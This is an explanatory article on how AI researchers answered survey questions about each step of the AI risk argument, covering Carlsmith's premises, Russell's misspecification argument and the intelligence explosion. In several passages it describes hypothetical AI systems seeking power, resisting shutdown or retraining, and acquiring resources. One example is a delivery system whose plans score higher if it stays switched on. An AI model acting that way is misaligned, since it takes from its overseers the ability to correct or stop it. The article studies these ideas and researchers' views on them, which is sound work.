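# What machine learning researchers say about the separate premises of the AI risk argument: the survey questions and their results

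## The surveys and the steps of the argument they ask about

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a large survey of artificial intelligence researchers that the research project AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. Its respondents have recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They give their views on how soon machines will match human abilities, how fast progress will then be, and whether the long-run effect on humanity will be good or bad. Most people who cite the survey cite only the probability of human extinction or something about as bad. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median answer in the 2023 wave was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording.

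The questionnaire also has items on the reasoning behind such a figure: whether it is hard to give an AI system the right goals, whether progress would become explosive, and whether AI systems would try to gain power. A premise item is a question about one step of the argument rather than the overall chance of catastrophe. Premise items get far less attention than the extinction figure, but they better show where researchers disagree with the argument.

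### The argument as a chain

The case for worrying about advanced AI comes in many versions. Most of them fit a chain of five steps:

1. Very capable AI arrives.
2. Its objectives are hard to get right.
3. A system with wrong objectives seeks power or resists correction.
4. People fail to contain it.
5. The result is catastrophic.

The difficulty in step 2, making an AI system pursue what people actually want, is called the alignment problem. Developers can only train a system towards something they can specify or measure, which is rarely everything they care about. For example, a system trained to maximise viewing time on a video site may do so by showing people whatever keeps them agitated.

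Step 3 rests on a claim called instrumental convergence, which holds that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same means, because almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that is still running and has money and computing power. On this view, a system could resist being switched off or retrained without being hostile, because either would get in the way of its goal.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote the best-known premise-by-premise version, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Carlsmith set 2070 as the deadline and described the systems in question by three properties: they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, engineering or political strategy; they make and carry out plans; and they have an accurate enough picture of the world to see what gaining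 power would do for them. Carlsmith then gave each premise a probability, on the assumption that all the premises before it are true:

- Building such systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070: 65 percent.
- There are strong incentives to build and deploy them: 80 percent.
- It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy: 40 percent.
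- Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with damage above a trillion dollars: 65 percent.
- This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40 percent.
- That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe: 95 percent.

Each figure is conditional on the earlier ones, so the probability that all six premises are true is their product: 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised this estimate to more than 10 percent.

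Carlsmith's figures are one person's judgments, and other people would divide the argument into different steps. Dividing it is useful here because someone who finds 5 percent far too high has to say which of the six numbers should be lower, which makes the disagreement specific.

An overall probability doesn't show which steps of the argument a researcher doubts. For example, two researchers working through the five-step chain might both put 90 percent on very capable AI arriving, 80 percent on a system with wrong objectives seeking power, and 90 percent on an uncontained system being catastrophic. One thinks alignment will probably be easy (10 percent on step 2) but that a misaligned system would be very hard to contain (80 percent on step 4). The other puts 80 percent on step 2 and 10 percent on step 4. Both get a total of 5.2 percent, so their answers would be identical in a survey that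 asked only for the total.

The two researchers would respond very differently to new evidence, though. Suppose experiments showed that training often produces the wrong goals, making 80 percent a reasonable estimate for step 2. The researcher who had expected alignment to be easy would have to raise their overall estimate from 5 percent to 41 percent. The researcher who trusts in containment already puts step 2 at 80 percent, and even certainty about that step would raise their overall estimate only to 6.5 percent.

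A respondent can also reach 5 percent without using the chain, because one of the ESPAI's extinction questions covers "future AI advances" in general. A researcher who thinks power-seeking machines are a fantasy can still give a substantial probability if they have in mind terrorists using AI to design a virus.

### Who takes part

For the 2016 survey, AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two main machine learning conferences, and 352 responded. For the 2022 survey, it invited a randomly chosen half of the researchers who had published at either conference in 2021, and 738 responded between June and August.

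The October 2023 wave was much larger. The organisers added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, collected about 21,800 names from the 2022 publications of all six venues, and found e-mail addresses for 20,066. They received 2,778 responses, about 15 percent of the working addresses. Because surveying a different population can change the results even if opinions stay the same, Grace and colleagues compared the NeurIPS and ICML authors in the 2023 sample with the whole sample. Where they checked, the two groups had very similar views, so it is reasonable to compare the 2022 and 2023 figures.

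Two peer-reviewed papers cover these three waves. The first, published in 2018, reports the 2016 results. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) covers both 2022 and 2023.

A fourth wave took place in 2024. At the end of October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon". AI Impacts has since published them in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which covers 1,580 people who had published at top AI venues. AI Impacts calls this the largest survey of AI researchers conducted at the time, which is hard to reconcile with the 2,778 responses to its own 2023 wave.

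The wording of the questions has barely changed. The organisers have made small edits to some task descriptions and added new questions, several of them in 2023. Some questions about the premises therefore have results going back to 2016, while others have results from only one of the first three waves.

### Who gets which question

AI Impacts sends most of its survey questions to a random subset of respondents, between 5 and 50 percent by its own account, so that it can ask more questions without making the survey longer. Most individual results from 2023 are therefore based on fewer than the 2,778 responses the survey received. In that wave, 299 people judged the argument that AI research done by AI would make progress explosive. Between 649 and 667 rated each of eleven traits that AI systems might have in 2043, and 1,345 said how much concern various scenarios deserve. The question about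 the long-run impact of advanced AI went to everyone, and 2,704 answered it.

A larger survey wave does not guarantee more answers to each question. The question about the explosive progress argument got 386 answers in 2022, more than in the larger wave, although the 2022 survey had about a quarter as many respondents.

Because questions are assigned at random, even a small subset of respondents is a fair sample of the people who took the survey, though its results are noisier. If half of 300 respondents pick an answer, the 95 percent margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way. With 1,345 respondents, it is a little under 3. A four-point shift between two waves could easily be noise on a question that only a small subset saw. These margins don't account for differences between researchers who took the survey and those who ignored the invitation, which could be a larger source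 of error.

Because the survey allocated questions at random, most of the people who judged the argument about explosive progress never saw the eleven traits, so the published results for the two items describe largely different groups. Carlsmith's six numbers are one person's estimates and depend on one another. The ESPAI results are closer to a set of separate polls, each about one link in the argument, so they don't show how a typical respondent would get from the first step to the last.

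### Terms in the questions

Many of the questions refer to high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. AI Impacts tells respondents that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asks them to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to think about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. This definition is strict enough to exclude a system that outdid every scientist but could not wire a house.

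The ESPAI's main question on the first step of the argument is also about HLMI. Respondents assume that science continues without major disruption and give three pairs of a year and the probability of HLMI by that year. The organisers fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and average the curves. In 2023, 1,714 people answered, and the averaged curve reached a 50 percent chance of HLMI in 2047. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2061 in the 2016 survey.

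Another random group, of 774 people, answered a question about the automation of all *occupations* instead of all tasks. Their 50 percent date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what explains the gap. It may be a framing effect, in which the wording or format of a question changes the answers even though the subject is the same.

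Few respondents seem to have doubted that very capable AI would come eventually, but they disagreed about when. That disagreement is easier to settle by waiting than disagreement about the later steps of the argument.

Most questions about the premises use a Likert scale, a set of ordered answer options. The options for the question about traits run from "very unlikely" to "very likely", with "even chance" in the middle. Other questions use scales from "no concern" to "extreme concern", or from "much easier" to "much harder".

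Results are often reported as the median, the middle answer when all the answers are ordered from lowest to highest. A few extreme answers affect the median less than the average. In 2023, the median probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome was 5 percent and the average was 9 percent. On a Likert scale, however, a median can hide disagreement. The median is "even chance" if everybody picks that answer, but it can also be "even chance" if two fifths of respondents say "very unlikely" and another two fifths say "very likely". The full spread of answers is therefore useful wherever it is available.

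### Matching questions to steps

AI Impacts did not design the ESPAI to test Carlsmith's premises, and its questions match the steps of his argument only loosely. The item closest to step 3 is about AI systems that take actions to attain power, and Grace and colleagues cite Carlsmith when they discuss it. But that item concerns "at least some" of the leading systems in 2043, and its wording does not mention wrong objectives. A respondent could rate the trait as likely because they expect somebody to build a system to seek power on purpose.

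The closest match for step 2 is a set of three questions about an argument that the computer scientist Stuart Russell made in 2014. He argued that a capable system with a slightly wrong objective will produce outcomes people do not want, and will also seek to survive and acquire resources. This argument covers both step 2 and step 3, so respondents cannot show that they accept one half and reject the other.

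No question covers containment alone. The closest is a version of the extinction question that names human inability to control AI systems as the cause, which combines steps 4 and 5. The questions about explosive progress are also relevant, since people would have less time to notice and correct a problem, but a researcher can expect explosive progress and still think that people would stay in control. The HLMI question doesn't cover Carlsmith's premise about incentives to deploy, because respondents are told to ignore adoption.

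Unlike Carlsmith's premises, the ESPAI questions are also not conditional on earlier steps of the argument. For example, respondents who judge how likely AI systems are to seek power do not first assume that alignment has proved hard. Multiplying the survey's answers together, as Carlsmith multiplied his own, would therefore give a meaningless number. The table pairs each step with the closest survey question and shows which of the first three waves included that question.

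| Step of the chain | Closest ESPAI question, in paraphrase | Waves |
|---|---|---|
| Very capable AI arrives | When will HLMI be feasible? | 2016, 2022, 2023 |
| Its objectives are hard to get right | How hard is the problem in Russell's argument, compared with other problems in AI? | 2016, 2022, 2023 |
| A system with wrong objectives seeks power or resists correction | How likely is it that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 will take actions to attain power? | 2023 |
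| People fail to contain it | How likely is it that human inability to control advanced AI will cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power? | 2022, 2023 |
| The result is catastrophic | If HLMI exists, how probable is an extremely bad long-run impact on humanity? | 2016, 2022, 2023 |

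## Is alignment an important, hard and worthwhile problem? The questions on Stuart Russell's argument

The ESPAI's three questions on Stuart Russell's argument follow a short passage that he wrote for a discussion on the website Edge. Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-wrote the standard textbook on artificial intelligence. After reading the passage, respondents said whether the argument points at an important problem, how valuable it is to work on that problem today, and how hard the problem is compared with others in AI.

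In 2022 and 2023, more than half of respondents rated the alignment problem very important or higher, and 57 percent thought it was harder than other problems in AI. Only about three in ten thought it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

### What respondents read

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) prints the passage, and respondents in the two later waves saw the same text. Russell's concern is that a machine would be very good at making decisions, meaning that it would choose actions with high expected utility. He sets aside the idea that it might become conscious. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely the action is to lead to each outcome. For example, an action that is equally likely to lead to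 an outcome worth 10 or one worth 0 has an expected utility of 5.

A machine like this will achieve high numbers whether or not the numbers reflect what people want. Russell makes three claims about it:

1. Its utility function may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down.
2. If it is capable enough, it will prefer to keep existing and to acquire physical resources and computing power, because these help it succeed at its task.
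3. If its objective leaves some variables out, it will often push those variables to extreme values, and people may care about one of them.

Russell's claim about survival and resources is known as instrumental convergence. He states it without qualification, as true of "any sufficiently capable intelligent system". Suppose a delivery system scores one point per parcel and can deliver 10 parcels a day. It will score 100 if its operators leave it on for ten days, but 30 if they switch it off after three. Plans that keep the system running therefore have a higher expected utility, and so do plans that get it a second van.

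Russell's argument needs all three claims. The problem begins with a mismatch between the objective and human values. The claim about omitted variables explains how even a small mismatch could do great damage, and the claim about survival explains why people might be unable to correct it.

### What happens to a variable that the objective leaves out

Russell states the claim about omitted variables mathematically. The outcome depends on n variables, but the objective depends on only k of them, where k is smaller than n. In the simplest case, n is 2 and k is 1. Suppose a system has 10 units of a resource to divide between x and y, and its objective counts only x. People need both together, so the value they get is √(xy), which is zero if either is missing.

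| x (scored) | y (not scored) | System's score | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The system chooses x = 10 and y = 0, which gives it the highest possible score and gives people nothing. An even split would have given them 5, the most they can get.

The score and the value to people rise together until x reaches 5. A weak optimiser that never got further would look well designed, and the fault in its objective would appear only when somebody replaced it with a more capable one. The loss also speeds up towards the end, since moving x from 5 to 9 lowers the value to people by 2 points and moving it the last unit lowers it by another 3.

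Including y in the objective is not enough to fix this. If the score is x + 0.1y, putting everything into x scores 10 and an even split scores 5.5, so y still gets nothing. The objective has to give y roughly the importance that people give it, which is why it matters that human values are hard to pin down.

The example depends on two assumptions. First, x and y compete for the same 10 units. If y had its own supply, the system would have no reason to change it. Second, people need some of each. If they cared only about the total, x + y, every split would be worth 10 to them. Russell allows for exceptions by writing that a system will "often" push the omitted variables to extremes. A researcher can also accept the mathematics but expect developers to notice the omitted variables and add them to the objective.

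### The answers in each wave

The table gives the percentage of respondents who chose each option. The 2016 figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the 2022 figures from *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) and the 2023 figures from *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2023).

| Question | Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
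|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the argument point at an important problem? | No, not a real problem | 11 | 4 | 5 |
| | No, not an important problem | 19 | 14 | 9 |
| | Yes, a moderately important problem | 31 | 24 | 32 |
| | Yes, a very important problem | 34 | 37 | 41 |
| | Yes, among the most important problems in the field | 5 | 21 | 13 |
| How valuable is it to work on this problem today, compared with other problems in AI? | Much less valuable | 22 | 10 | 8 |
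| | Less valuable | 41 | 30 | 22 |
| | As valuable | 28 | 33 | 39 |
| | More valuable | 7 | 19 | 22 |
| | Much more valuable | 1.4 | 8 | 9 |
| How hard is this problem, compared with other problems in AI? | Much easier | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| | Easier | 19 | 9 | 10 |
| | As hard | 42 | 29 | 30 |
| | Harder | 23 | 31 | 36 |
| | Much harder | 10 | 26 | 21 |

For the 2016 wave, the paper's results table labels the fourth answer on importance "Yes, an important problem", but the questionnaire AI Impacts published has "a very important problem", as in the later waves. If respondents saw the questionnaire's wording, the three years are comparable, and the paper's label understates the concern of the 34 percent who chose that answer.

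The share of respondents who rated the problem very important or higher rose from 39 percent in 2016 to 58 percent in 2022, and was 54 percent in 2023. The share who thought it harder than other AI problems rose from 33 percent to 57 percent and stayed there. Opinion on the value of working on the problem now changed the most. In 2016, 63 percent rated this work less valuable than work on other AI problems and 8 percent rated it more valuable. By 2022 the figures were 40 and 27 percent, and in 2023 they were 30 and 31 percent.

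In 2023, between 1,274 and 1,322 people answered each question. Fewer people answered in the earlier waves. Grace and colleagues report that a separate question on AI safety research, which got about as many answers as the Russell questions in 2023, got 167 in 2016 and 263 in 2022. If the Russell questions got similar numbers of answers in those years, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points for 2016 and 6 for 2022. The changes between 2016 and 2022 are much too large to be noise. The four-point fall in importance between 2022 and 2023 could easily be noise, but the ten-point fall in the share choosing "less valuable" or "much less valuable" probably isn't.

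Most of the change came before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, almost four months after that year's survey had closed. The change may have come from newcomers with different views rather than from researchers changing their minds, because each wave surveyed a new sample from a fast-growing field. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years, so most respondents had not yet entered it in 2016.

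The share who placed the problem among the most important in the field moved the other way, falling from 21 percent in 2022 to 13 percent in 2023. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, finds this puzzling because the ratings of difficulty and present value did not fall, and wonders whether it is "merely noise". Noise is unlikely to explain the 8-point drop, since chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 5 points in samples of roughly this size.

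Mowshowitz also suggests that researchers were giving more moderate answers overall, perhaps because the subject had become mainstream. The other answers on importance fit this fairly well. "Moderately important" gained 8 points and "very important" gained 4, while "not an important problem" lost 5. The share choosing "much harder" also fell, from 26 to 21 percent. The wider range of conferences in the 2023 sample could have contributed too, though probably not much.

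### Important and hard, but no more valuable to work on

Grace and colleagues write that respondents in 2023 saw the problem as important and difficult, but not as more valuable to work on than other problems. Mowshowitz thinks this makes little sense. He can see how somebody might think alignment is easy, but calls it absurd that so few respondents placed it among the most important problems in the field.

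Part of the gap comes from the answer options. A respondent can call any number of problems "very important", but can't rate all of them as more valuable than the others. Someone who thinks this is one of many very important problems in AI should answer "very important" to one question and "as valuable" to the other. On importance, only the answer "among the most important problems in the field" compares the problem with the rest of the field. In 2023, 13 percent chose that answer, while 31 percent rated present work on the problem as more valuable than work on other problems. The two options have different thresholds, but on this comparison researchers do not seem to undervalue present work.

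Rating the problem "as valuable" as others is hardly a dismissal either, since most respondents have built their careers on those other problems. AI Impacts counted this answer as support in 2016, when it reported that a third of researchers (36 percent) thought the problem at least as valuable to work on as others. That share rose to 60 percent in 2022 and 70 percent in 2023.

Some respondents must have thought that the problem mattered but that work on it could wait. In 2016, 70 percent rated the problem as at least moderately important, and 63 percent rated working on it now as less valuable than working on other problems. Those shares add up to 133 percent, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 33 percent held both views. The same calculation gives a minimum of 22 percent for 2022 and 16 percent for 2023.

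However, the totals do not show that people who rated the problem as *very* important took this view. In 2023, 54 percent rated it that highly and 30 percent rated present work as less valuable, so the two groups might not overlap at all.

Somebody might think a problem important and still rate present work on it low because they believe that it is too early to make progress, that nobody has a promising approach, or that the problem will be solved anyway as people build better AI systems. These explanations are needed only for the 30 percent who rated present work as less valuable. The 39 percent who chose "as valuable" were saying that other problems deserve work just as much.

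The expected date of HLMI may explain some of the change in how researchers rated present work on the problem, but it can't explain most of it. Russell's argument is about highly advanced AI, and in 2016 the combined forecast put a 50 percent chance of HLMI 45 years away. A researcher could reasonably doubt that work done in 2016 would apply to systems built in 2061. But if this were the main reason for low ratings, the ratings should have improved most when the forecast date moved closer. Between 2016 and 2022 the date moved only one year earlier, while the share who thought present work less valuable fell by 23 percentage points. Between 2022 and 2023 the date moved 13 years earlier, and the share fell by only 10 points. The date may still explain some of the change because the wait was already seven years shorter in 2022 than in 2016.

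There is some weak evidence on the other side. In 2016 AI Impacts asked respondents for the most important misunderstandings behind people's concerns about AI. The most common specific answer, given by 13 of the 74 who described one, was that people underestimate how far away human-level AI is. But a respondent can think the public is too worried about the near future without thinking that research should wait.

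The mathematician Richard Hamming argued that a problem is not important, whatever its consequences, unless somebody has a reasonable way to attack it. A researcher who agreed with Hamming and saw no way to attack alignment would have rated its importance low. Others may call the problem important but consider present work on it a waste of time.

The difficulty question is a weak test of whether difficulty puts researchers off. Between 2016 and 2022, the share who thought the problem harder than others rose by 24 percentage points. If that had put them off, their ratings of the value of working on the problem now should have fallen, but those rose too. The test is weak because researchers can think a problem harder than others without thinking it hopeless, and difficulty can be a reason to start early.

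A researcher might expect companies to solve the alignment problem without any special effort, because they have a commercial reason to build systems that do what their customers want. None of the three questions measures how many researchers hold this view. The closest evidence is the share of respondents who thought the problem was easier than other problems, which fell from 26 percent in 2016 to 13 percent in 2023. Most respondents also wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, which would be odd if they expected companies to solve the problem anyway, although AI safety research covers much more than alignment.

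AI Impacts has published the individual answers in anonymised form, and they could help explain how researchers rated present work on Russell's problem. Since the survey assigned questions at random, about 800 of the 1,321 people who rated this work in 2023 should also have forecast the date of HLMI. If those who expect HLMI later rate the work lower, that would support the view that many researchers think it is too early to work on the problem. The answers could also show whether people who find the problem much harder than other problems in AI see less value in working on it, but they couldn't identify the people who expect it to be solved anyway.

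### What a "yes" shows

The main weakness of these questions is that respondents give one verdict on a passage that makes several claims. Any researcher who has trained a system on an imperfect measure of success knows that the system can do well on the measure and badly at the task. That experience is a good reason to accept the claim about omitted variables, but it is much weaker evidence that a capable system would try to stay switched on. A respondent who accepts the first claim and rejects the second can still answer "yes, a very important problem", while another with the same views might answer "no" because they take the question to be about the whole argument.

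The claims also differ in strength. Russell says that a utility function *may* fail to match human values and that the result *may* be highly undesirable, and both claims are hard to dispute. The claim that any sufficiently capable system *will* prefer to survive and acquire resources is much stronger. The survey is therefore better evidence that researchers think objectives are hard to get right than that they expect systems with wrong objectives to seek power. When AI Impacts asked separately about power-seeking in 2023, respondents were far more sceptical.

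Bundling also affects the follow-up questions, which ask how hard "this problem" is and how valuable it is to work on. Respondents rate whichever problem they found in the passage. One may be thinking of a video site that learns to recommend upsetting clips, and another of a machine that can't be switched off. Neither the passage nor the questions use the phrase "alignment problem", but in the 2024 preprint on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues wrote that a majority had called the alignment problem very important or better. In the 2025 journal version, they describe the same result as being about "Russell's description of a key concern with highly advanced AI", which is closer to what respondents read.

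Russell's name may also have influenced the answers. Many respondents will have learned the basics of AI from his textbook, and some may have been reluctant to say that the problem he described was "not a real problem". Nobody can tell how large any such effect was, because every respondent saw his name.

Other ESPAI questions show that the effect of wording varies widely. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the forecast for full automation by about 70 years, but when AI Impacts added an example about bias to its definition of AI safety research for half of the 2023 respondents, the answers barely changed. Showing a random half of respondents the passage without Russell's name would be an easy way to measure the effect of naming him.

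The answer options on importance lean towards "yes" as well, since three of the five begin with "yes", including the middle one, "moderately important". People who are unsure often choose the middle of a scale, which here counts as agreement. The 86 percent who gave some kind of "yes" in 2023 are therefore weaker evidence of concern than the 54 percent who chose one of the top two answers. The passage also gives only Russell's side.

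AI Impacts tested its questions by having people take the survey while saying aloud what they thought each question meant. This is a good way to find confusing wording, but a clearly worded question can still ask about three things at once.

Finally, a researcher can agree that an argument "points at an important problem" without accepting its conclusion. Engineers agree that metal fatigue is an important problem in aircraft design, but they still fly because they expect other engineers to deal with it. Similarly, a researcher can call alignment very important and hard while putting the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent.

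### How the result fits with life in the field

The answers seem to clash with some accounts of how machine learning researchers talk about safety. *A Bird's Eye View of the ML Field*, a 2022 post by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside on the forum LessWrong, describes "safety" and "value alignment" as generally "toxic words" in the field. According to the post, safety was becoming more respectable through its links with topics such as reliability, but researchers often dismissed talk of superintelligence as science fiction.

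A reader pointed to the 2016 survey, in which 70 percent said that Russell's argument points at an important problem, and asked how both could be true. The reader wondered whether a new survey would give different results, or whether the answers misrepresented researchers' views, perhaps because people tend to agree with statements they read in a survey.

Woodside replied that the description rested mainly on Hendrycks's years of experience in the field, and that surveys do not always capture how people feel about a research area or the people who work in it. Woodside also argued that whether an argument points at an important problem is quite a different question from whether researchers should be working now to prevent an existential catastrophe. On the survey's next question, more than 60 percent of respondents had rated present work on the problem as less valuable than other work. Hendrycks's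 experience was more recent than the survey, but Woodside did not think this was a good basis for guessing what a new survey would find.

The two questions do differ, and the survey and the post could both be right. The post describes what researchers say in front of colleagues, whereas the survey results are anonymous. Russell also avoids much of what researchers dislike, according to the post. His passage doesn't contain the words "safety" or "superintelligence", and he opens by rejecting the "spooky" version of the worry. Someone who dismisses talk of AI taking over the world could still find the mathematics convincing.

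Another ESPAI question suggests that many researchers separate the technical argument from popular fears. In 2023, 55 percent said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Katja Grace, who leads the survey, noted in a 2017 blog post on the 2016 answers to this question that "people's concerns" could mean Russell's worry about omitted variables or journalists' worries about killer robots, and that any errors behind the two were probably different.

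Woodside's point about present work has weakened since then. When AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, the share of respondents who rated work on the problem as less valuable than other work had fallen from 63 to 40 percent. A year later it was 30 percent.

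## Would AI progress become explosive? Three questions on the intelligence explosion

If a capable AI system has the wrong objective, people need time to notice and correct it. They would have much less time in an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, so that progress becomes many times faster within a few years. AI Impacts has asked three questions about this in the ESPAI since 2016.

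In each of the first three waves, about half of respondents gave the argument for an intelligence explosion at least an even chance of being broadly correct, but only about three in ten called it likely. Other respondents estimated the chance that advanced AI would make technological progress about ten times faster. Their median estimates were 20 percent within two years of HLMI and 80 percent within thirty years.

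### How the feedback loop would work

The statistician I. J. Good described the idea of an intelligence explosion in talks in 1962 and 1963 and in a 1966 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could then design an even better one.

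A loop like this does not have to end in an explosion, because research may get harder as the easy discoveries run out. Suppose that the first doubling of AI ability takes a year, and that each doubling makes the AI systems doing the research twice as fast. If each doubling also needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. Other assumptions about the work give very different results:

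| Work for each doubling, compared with the one before | Length of the second doubling | When progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 9 months | After 3.6 years |
| 1.9 times | 11.4 months | After 18 years |
| 2 times | 12 months | Never |
| 2.5 times | 15 months | Never, because progress slows down |

Researchers who agree that AI systems will do the research could still disagree about an explosion because they have different views on how quickly research gets harder. Critics such as the AI researcher François Chollet, who wrote *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, think that diminishing returns or other constraints would prevent an explosion.

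Faster researchers also can't speed up every part of a project. If a project spends a tenth of its time waiting for experiments to finish, researchers who did everything else instantly would still have to wait that long. Progress could then be at most ten times as fast as before.

### What respondents read

One of the three questions asks respondents how likely they think it is that an argument made by "some people" is "broadly correct". The argument is that if AI systems do "nearly all research and development", improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. In less than five years, according to the argument, this feedback loop could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster" (over ten times). Respondents answer on a five-point scale from "quite unlikely (0-20%)" to "quite likely (81-100%)".

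The other two questions ask for probabilities. Respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and give two figures, one for within two years of that point and one for within thirty:

- In the question about a technological speed-up, they estimate the chance that machine intelligence will make technology worldwide improve dramatically faster, for example ten times as fast.
- In the question about vastly better machines, they estimate the chance of machine intelligence that is "vastly better than humans at all professions", which the questionnaire explains as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper".

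AI Impacts used the same wording in 2016 as in the later waves. Some respondents in 2016 received more than one of the questions, but in 2023 each received only one. The 2023 answers therefore can't show whether the people who find the argument convincing also expect a fast speed-up.

### The answers in each wave

This table gives the percentage of respondents who chose each answer about the argument.

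| How likely is the argument to be broadly correct? | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12 | 7 | 9 |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17 | 26 | 20 |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 21 | 21 | 24 |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24 | 26 | 24 |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26 | 20 | 23 |
| *At least an even chance* | *50* | *54* | *53* |
| *Likely or quite likely* | *29* | *33* | *29* |
| *Number of answers* | *232* | *386* | *299* |

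Opinion on the argument is spread almost evenly across the scale. In 2023 no answer attracted more than 24 percent of respondents, and each of the middle three attracted at least 20 percent. The median answer was an "about even chance" that the argument is correct, but this was not a consensus, since almost as many respondents chose "quite unlikely".

The median probabilities for the other two questions are below.

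| Event | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic technological speed-up within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Dramatic technological speed-up within 30 years of HLMI | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Machines vastly better at all professions within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Machines vastly better at all professions within 30 years of HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Between 213 and 225 people answered each of these in 2016, between 339 and 371 in 2022, and between 281 and 298 in 2023.

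The 2016 column for the argument uses the figures in the paper on that wave by Grace and colleagues, which differ slightly from those AI Impacts gave when it reported the 2022 results. The shares for "about even chance" and "quite unlikely" are 21 and 26 percent in the paper, but 22 and 25 percent in the AI Impacts report. One percentage point is only about two people here, but it affects the median. In the paper's figures, respondents split 50–50 between the top three answers and the bottom two, so the median falls on the border between "unlikely" and "about even chance". In the AI Impacts figures, it falls just inside "about even chance", which is the median that later publications report.

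Two other errors could mislead readers. The text of Grace and colleagues' 2024 preprint gives the longer period for vastly better machines as 20 years, but the paper's table and the questionnaire give 30. A chart in the 2025 journal version lists the percentages for the argument in reverse, so "quite likely" appears beside 0–20 percent.

### An argument and two forecasts

Respondents to the 2023 survey assessed whether the argument was broadly correct, but a chart caption in both versions of the paper presents their answers as a prediction. According to the caption, a majority think there is at least an even chance that technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years of HLMI. The argument starts from AI systems doing nearly all research and development, and does not involve HLMI. It also concludes only that the loop *could* produce a tenfold speed-up, which is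 easier to accept than a claim that it will. A respondent might call the argument broadly correct and still expect something to prevent the speed-up.

The word "broadly" leaves more room for interpretation. As with Russell's argument, respondents give one answer to more than one claim. It is hard to deny that better AI would speed up research if AI did nearly all of it, but a tenfold speed-up in under five years is a much bolder claim. Someone who expects a fivefold speed-up over ten years might reasonably answer "likely" or "unlikely", depending on whether they think the argument's numbers are essential to it.

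The questions also ask about periods that start at different times. HLMI includes physical tasks, so AI systems might take over nearly all research well before HLMI arrives, and a speed-up could be over by then. Anyone who expects this should give a low chance of a dramatic *increase* in the two years after HLMI, even though they believe in an intelligence explosion.

Few respondents probably had that order of events in mind. In 2016, one group's median estimate was 40 years until a 50 percent chance of HLMI, while another group's was 50 years until a 50 percent chance that the job of AI researcher would be automated. These answers are hard to reconcile, since HLMI covers everything an AI researcher does, but they don't suggest that researchers expected AI to take over their own work early.

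The forecasts allow a rough check on the answers about the argument. If the chance of a speed-up is 20 percent after two years and 80 percent after thirty, the chance after five years must be somewhere in between. A straight line gives about 26 percent. If the yearly chance stays the same as in the first two years, the result is about 43 percent. The median answer about the argument was in the range of 41 to 60 percent, so respondents found the argument somewhat more likely to be right than the forecasts would suggest. The argument's looser wording could explain the difference.

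One forecast concerns technology in general, and the other concerns the abilities or cost of AI systems. In every wave, respondents thought the technological speed-up more likely than the vastly better machines. Machines only slightly better than human researchers could speed up technology a great deal if there were millions of them, although ten times faster progress should soon improve AI as well. The condition about *all* professions is also hard to meet, since a single exception makes it false.

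The word "professions" may also have lowered the estimates. ESPAI respondents give much later dates for automating all occupations than for automating all tasks, and only the question about vastly better machines mentions professions. AI Impacts has not tested a version of that question with "tasks" in place of "professions".

### More doubt about the speed than about the change

In their 2017 paper on the first wave, Grace and colleagues used a heading that described explosive progress after HLMI as "possible but improbable", and supported it with the two-year answers. That description does not fit the thirty-year answers, in which the same respondents gave a dramatic speed-up a median probability of 80 percent.

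At least half of respondents put the chance of a technological speed-up within thirty years of HLMI at 80 percent or higher, and at least half put it at 20 percent or lower for the first two years. Most of the doubt about a speed-up therefore concerns how soon it would follow HLMI. Respondents were more doubtful that machines would become vastly better than people at all professions, giving a median chance of 60 percent even after thirty years.

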